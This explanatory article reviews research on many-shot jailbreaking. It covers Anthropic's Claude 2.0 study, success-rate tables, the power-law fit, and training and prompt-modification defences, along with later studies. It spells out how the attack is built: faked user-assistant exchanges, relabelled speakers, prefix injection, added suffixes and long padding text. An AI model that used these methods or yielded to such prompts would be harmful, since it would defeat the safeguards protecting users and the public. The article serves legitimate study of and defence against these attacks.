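3. The researchers shuffled the questions and answers and formatted them as a conversation between a user and the model under attack.
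4. They added the target question and sent everything as a single prompt.

Outsiders could do the same with an open model that has no safety training. They would need API access for the standard version of the attack, because Claude's website did not let people insert invented replies into a conversation.

The helpful-only model wrote about 10,000 questions in four categories, and the researchers checked 200 from each category by hand. Claude 2.0 itself then classified each reply as a refusal or potentially harmful, using about 12 labelled examples as a guide. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. They did not measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker, though the attack caused little loss of capability in later models.

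### Success rates on Claude 2.0

The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Shots | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
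| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

In every category, the success rate was still rising at 205 shots, where the published figures for these requests end. Anthropic says it tested up to 256 shots across the study. Claude 2.0 was most resistant to requests for violent or hateful content. The gap between the success rates for deception and discrimination at 205 shots could be due to chance, since the margins of error are up to about six percentage points.

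The researchers also tried to make Claude 2.0 insult people. They took 568 harmless questions and filled the prompt with examples of an assistant answering such questions rudely. With about eight shots, half of the replies were insulting, and with 256, more than 90% were. In a third test, the model answered yes-or-no questions designed to reveal traits such as narcissism. With more than 128 shots, it gave the answer that matched the bad trait nearly every time.

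A separate part of Anthropic's team wrote its own code and tried the attack on the 200 standard requests in *HarmBench*. With 128 shots, it worked on 31% of them. In the benchmark's own tests of these requests on Claude 2.0, PAIR had worked on only 2%. Anthropic's team judged the replies with GPT-4 instead of the benchmark's classifier, but this is unlikely to have inflated the 31%. In a large set of replies judged by both, GPT-4 was usually the one that rated a reply harmless when they disagreed.

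The true rate may be higher. The team took its example answers from replies that earlier attacks had obtained in *HarmBench*, and the attack did worst on the kinds of harm that had few distinct requests to draw on. The tests ran through Anthropic's API, so any filters active there failed to stop nearly a third of the attacks.

### The comparison with other developers' models

Anthropic compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, but only on yes-or-no questions about psychopathy. With around 128 shots, all five models gave psychopathic answers almost every time. Anthropic left out Google's models because they did not provide the token probabilities it needed.

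Claude 2.0 therefore had no visible advantage over GPT-4 on this attack, although it had done much better against PAIR and transferred suffixes. The comparison is weak evidence about more dangerous requests, because a one-word answer about a personality trait is far less harmful than help building a weapon, and developers had less reason to train their models against it. Anthropic gives no success rates for the other models on the four categories of malicious use, so GPT-4 could have been either easier or harder to jailbreak there.

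Anthropic described the attack to other developers before publishing it. It argued that the method was so simple that someone else would probably discover it soon, if they had not already. It also judged that existing models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was a good time to work on the problem.

### How the attack grows with the number of shots

Counting successes is a poor way to study an attack that rarely works. If 16 extra shots raise the chance of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a few hundred requests will probably record no successes either way. The researchers therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a particular harmful reply, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. NLL is the same kind of number as GCG's loss, and it falls as the attack gets stronger.

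Averaged over many requests, the NLL followed a power law:

NLL(n) = C × n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of shots. The exponent a determines how quickly the NLL falls as the attacker adds shots. K is a floor that the NLL approaches but never goes below, and C determines how far above the floor it starts. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL(n) = log C − a × log n

which is a straight line with a slope of −a on a graph with logarithmic scales. Anthropic could use lines like this to forecast how long a prompt would have to be for an attack to work.

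If a is 0.5 and K is 0, increasing n from 4 shots to 256, a factor of 64, divides the NLL by the square root of 64, or 8. If the NLL was 4 at 4 shots, the model would give the harmful reply with a probability of e^(−4), or 1.8%. At 256 shots, the NLL would be 0.5 and the probability would be e^(−0.5), or 61%.

These invented numbers fit a short answer, such as a yes or no about psychopathy. A detailed harmful reply is hundreds of tokens long, and a model is very unlikely to produce the exact text the researchers had in mind, so the NLLs on the malicious requests were in the hundreds. A fall from 500 to 450 still leaves that text extremely unlikely, but it suggests that other ways of complying are also becoming more likely.

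The formula also breaks down at zero shots, where it gives an infinite NLL. The researchers found that a modified version worked better for small numbers of shots:

NLL(n) = C × (1 + n/m)^(−a) + K

The extra constant m sets roughly how many shots are needed before the curve behaves like an ordinary power law. As the researchers point out, an extra constant often improves a fit, so the better fit alone doesn't show that this version is correct.

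### Why more examples keep helping

Claude's base model, before safety training, followed the same kind of curve on six sets of ordinary questions, including trivia and common-sense reasoning. The researchers take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning applied to a harmful task. If they are right, training the weakness away might also make the model worse at learning from a user's legitimate examples. The evidence is indirect, however, because two curves of the same shape can have different causes.

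The researchers also worked out how a power law could arise in a much simplified model, where one component averages a signal from every example in the prompt. Each signal has a part shared by all the examples, such as "answer the question", and a random part from the example's own subject. Averaging cancels much of the random part. With n examples, what remains is typically proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

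If v is the shared signal and d is the remaining random part, the chance of success is approximately

f(v) + f′(v) × d + ½ × f″(v) × d²

where f turns a signal into a probability, and f′ and f″ are its first and second derivatives. The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The Anthropic paper of April 2024 stopped there and arrived at an exponent of 0.5, the value in the example above. The later conference version averages over many random prompts. Since d is zero on average, the second term disappears, leaving the third, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The exponent is then 1.

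This derivation makes a power law plausible but doesn't predict the exponent for a real model. The researchers left testing whether Claude processes examples this way to future work. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, a June 2026 paper, cites later evidence that harmful or false examples take effect in the last stages of a model's processing, where some components copy misleading patterns from the prompt.

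When Anthropic ran the attack on models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones learned faster from the examples, with higher exponents, and so needed fewer shots. *HarmBench* had found no clear effect of size within a model family for other attacks. The difference makes sense if many-shot jailbreaking depends on in-context learning, which tends to improve with size.

The pattern may not hold for every task. On a test of truthfulness and a set of school maths problems, a single exponent fit the results well for all sizes of an older family of models. The larger models had a lower floor, K, but did not learn faster from the examples. A single exponent did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

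### Changing the topic or the format

An attacker who doesn't know how to make a biological weapon can't fill a prompt with correct instructions for making one, so the researchers tested examples on different topics from the target question. When the target was about deception, a mix of examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception. Examples only about discrimination failed. For most other targets, mixed examples from other categories worked less well than matching ones, but success still rose with the number of examples. The researchers suggest that a long enough prompt with varied enough examples might work as a universal jailbreak.

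Changing the format did not stop the attack either. A filter could detect prompts that repeat the user and assistant labels hundreds of times, so the researchers tried swapping the labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". In the insults test, these changes altered C but had little effect on the exponent. If anything, they made the attack stronger, possibly because safety training had not covered the unfamiliar formats.

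The researchers then examined the model's internal representations as it processed conversations in which "banana" and "orange" replaced the usual speaker labels. Over the first few exchanges, the representations of these words moved towards those of the usual labels. The model had inferred from the conversation which word stood for the user and which for the assistant.

The attack can work with a shorter prompt when combined with another jailbreak. The researchers added an agreeable opening to the answer in every example and after the final question, much like the prefix injection in *Jailbroken*. This raised the success rate at every prompt length they tested. In the *HarmBench* test, wording the examples like other known attacks raised the success rate from 31% to about 40%.

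Adding a GCG suffix to every question made harmful replies much more likely when the prompt contained no examples, but it made much less difference in long prompts. The researchers suspected that the suffix worked only in certain positions. When they searched for a new suffix using a prompt with ten examples, the new suffix's effect did not depend strongly on the number of examples.

### Training made the attack longer, not impossible

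A developer can stop many-shot jailbreaking by shortening the context window, but legitimate users would lose the long window too. Anthropic first looked for a solution in training.

As ordinary safety training went on, both fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning made harmful replies less likely when the prompt contained few or no examples. This raised C in the power law but did not lower the exponent, so each doubling of the number of shots still helped the attacker as much as before.

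Training against the attack itself gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers after up to ten shots, then tested it with up to 30. They also used reinforcement learning on a smaller model, which the April version of the paper identifies as Claude Instant. In both cases, C rose again but the exponent hardly changed.

The next table shows why this matters. It continues the earlier example (a = 0.5, K = 0) and compares the original value of C with double that value.

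| Shots | Chance of the harmful reply with C = 8 | With C = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% |

At four shots, doubling C makes the harmful reply more than 50 times less likely, so a test with short prompts would show a large improvement. But an attacker who uses four times as many shots gets exactly the old success rate back. In general, doubling C means the attacker needs 2^(1/a) times as many shots, which is only twice as many if the exponent a is 1 but 16 times as many if it is 0.25.

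The researchers acknowledge that raising C could therefore be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. They doubt that this protection would last, because context windows keep growing and other jailbreaks can bring C back down. However, their evidence on targeted training stops at 30 shots, so assuming that the exponent would have stayed the same over hundreds of shots is an extrapolation. They also leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

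### Changing the prompt before Claude reads it

Anthropic had more success when it left the model alone and altered the prompt. It compared two methods on Claude 2.0 using 205-shot attacks.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 examples of refusals before the prompt | 54% |
| Written warnings before and after the prompt | 2% |

The warnings told Claude that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse, but also that the question might be harmless. They kept the success rate low for shorter attacks as well.

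The conference paper's main text describes these figures as covering only deception requests, but its appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rates at 205 shots in the earlier table average 59%, close to the 61% here, while the rate for deception alone was 73%.

Anthropic did not report how often the warnings made Claude refuse harmless requests, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Claude 2.1 already refused many of these by mistake, and adding a warning to every prompt could have made that worse. Adding it only to prompts that a classifier flags, as Anthropic's prompt modification system does, could reduce these mistaken refusals. Anthropic said in its announcement that some protections were already in place, but not which ones or how they affected the attack's success rates in practice.

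The 20 refusals may have failed because more than 200 harmful examples came after them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) instead tested a single example of safe behavior at the end of the prompt. This substantially reduced the attack's success on both open models and models behind an API, and mostly preserved their usefulness. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that the position of safe examples matters more than their number.

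### Training that flattened the curve

Nina Panickssery, one of the researchers on Anthropic's study, later helped to show that training can do more than raise C. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer, and others were ordinary conversations, included to keep the model useful.

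They combined this with a second defence. Chat models use special tokens to mark who is speaking, and a company that runs a model can delete these from a user's text, so the attacker has to invent other labels. Half of the attacks in the training data used invented labels so that the model would learn to recognise those too.

The table shows how often the model gave an inappropriate reply to the longest attacks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Most of these attacks had 48 shots.

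| Test | No defence | Special tokens deleted | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

After fine-tuning, extra shots made harmful replies more likely by a much smaller amount, and often not at all. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the invented labels in their training data. They report that without these labels, the model did not learn to resist attacks outside its training set.

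The model kept its ability to learn from harmless examples and refused fewer harmless requests than before. The main drawback was in style. Two AI judges compared replies in long everyday conversations, and both preferred the original model's answers more often.

This result disproves the strongest reading of Anthropic's study, that fine-tuning can't change the exponent, but it doesn't show that the same method would have protected Claude 2.0. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and deleting the special tokens may have worked so well partly because the model was bad at learning new labels. Anthropic's larger model learned them after a few exchanges.

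The tests were also short. Ackerman and Panickssery used the model with a context window of only 8,192 tokens. They trained it on attacks with up to 49 shots for harmful questions and 65 for insults, so the 48-shot tests didn't exceed the lengths it had seen in training. Anthropic had run a harder test, training on ten shots and testing on 30. On the first set of harmful questions, the fine-tuned model's curve still sloped downwards. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin to succeed on those questions at around 256 shots, which would need a window four times as long.

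### Long prompts without harmful examples

Anthropic said the attack works because the model imitates harmful examples. Two studies from 2025 found that a long prompt can weaken a model's refusals even when the request is the only harmful part.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, placed a harmful request at the start of the prompt and followed it with thousands of tokens of harmless text on a related subject. For a request about explosives, the text might be a textbook passage on chemistry. They tested this method on 80 requests from *HarmBench* and compared it with many-shot jailbreaking.

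| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 23.7% | 23.7% | 58% | 23% |
| Request with long harmless text | 58.8% | 42.5% | 54.5% | 28.8% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 45.0% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |

The harmless text more than doubled the success rate on Llama but barely changed it on Gemini, where harmful examples worked much better. On Mistral, longer text reduced refusals without producing more harmful answers, apparently because the model became worse at the task. On Llama, text on unrelated subjects had much less effect, so length alone was not enough there either.

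In prompts of 20,000 tokens, the attack worked best when the request came at the beginning and much less well when it came at the end. Shah and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly shows models a harmful request followed immediately by a refusal, and that a long passage between the request and the response breaks this pattern. They recommend that software that handles long documents put the user's request last.

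*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) comes closer to Anthropic's setup because it kept the question-and-answer format. Prompts filled with 512 copies of a single example were enough to jailbreak Llama models, and copies of a safe example were particularly effective. An attacker using a safe example wouldn't need to collect or generate harmful answers, and a filter that looks for harmful examples would find none.

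Given these results, imitation does not fully explain many-shot jailbreaking in general. The results challenge Anthropic's account of Claude 2.0 less. Neither study reports testing that model, and Anthropic's attacks put the harmful question last, where long harmless text had helped least. If length had been the main cause, the prompts that contained only examples of discrimination should also have worked on questions about deception. They were long and full of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, yet they did not get Claude 2.0 to answer those questions.

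Newer models still respond to the content of the examples. In tests with text and images, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found that success rose steadily with the number of harmful examples on every model, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. It also rose with the share of the examples that were harmful. The paper treats each harmful example as evidence that shifts the model towards harmful replies, and each harmless one as evidence against. If a model started with odds of 1 to 1,000 in favor of complying and each harmful example doubled them, ten examples would bring the odds to about even. Replacing some of those with harmless examples would lower the odds again. With the Llama models, by contrast, safe examples made the attack work.
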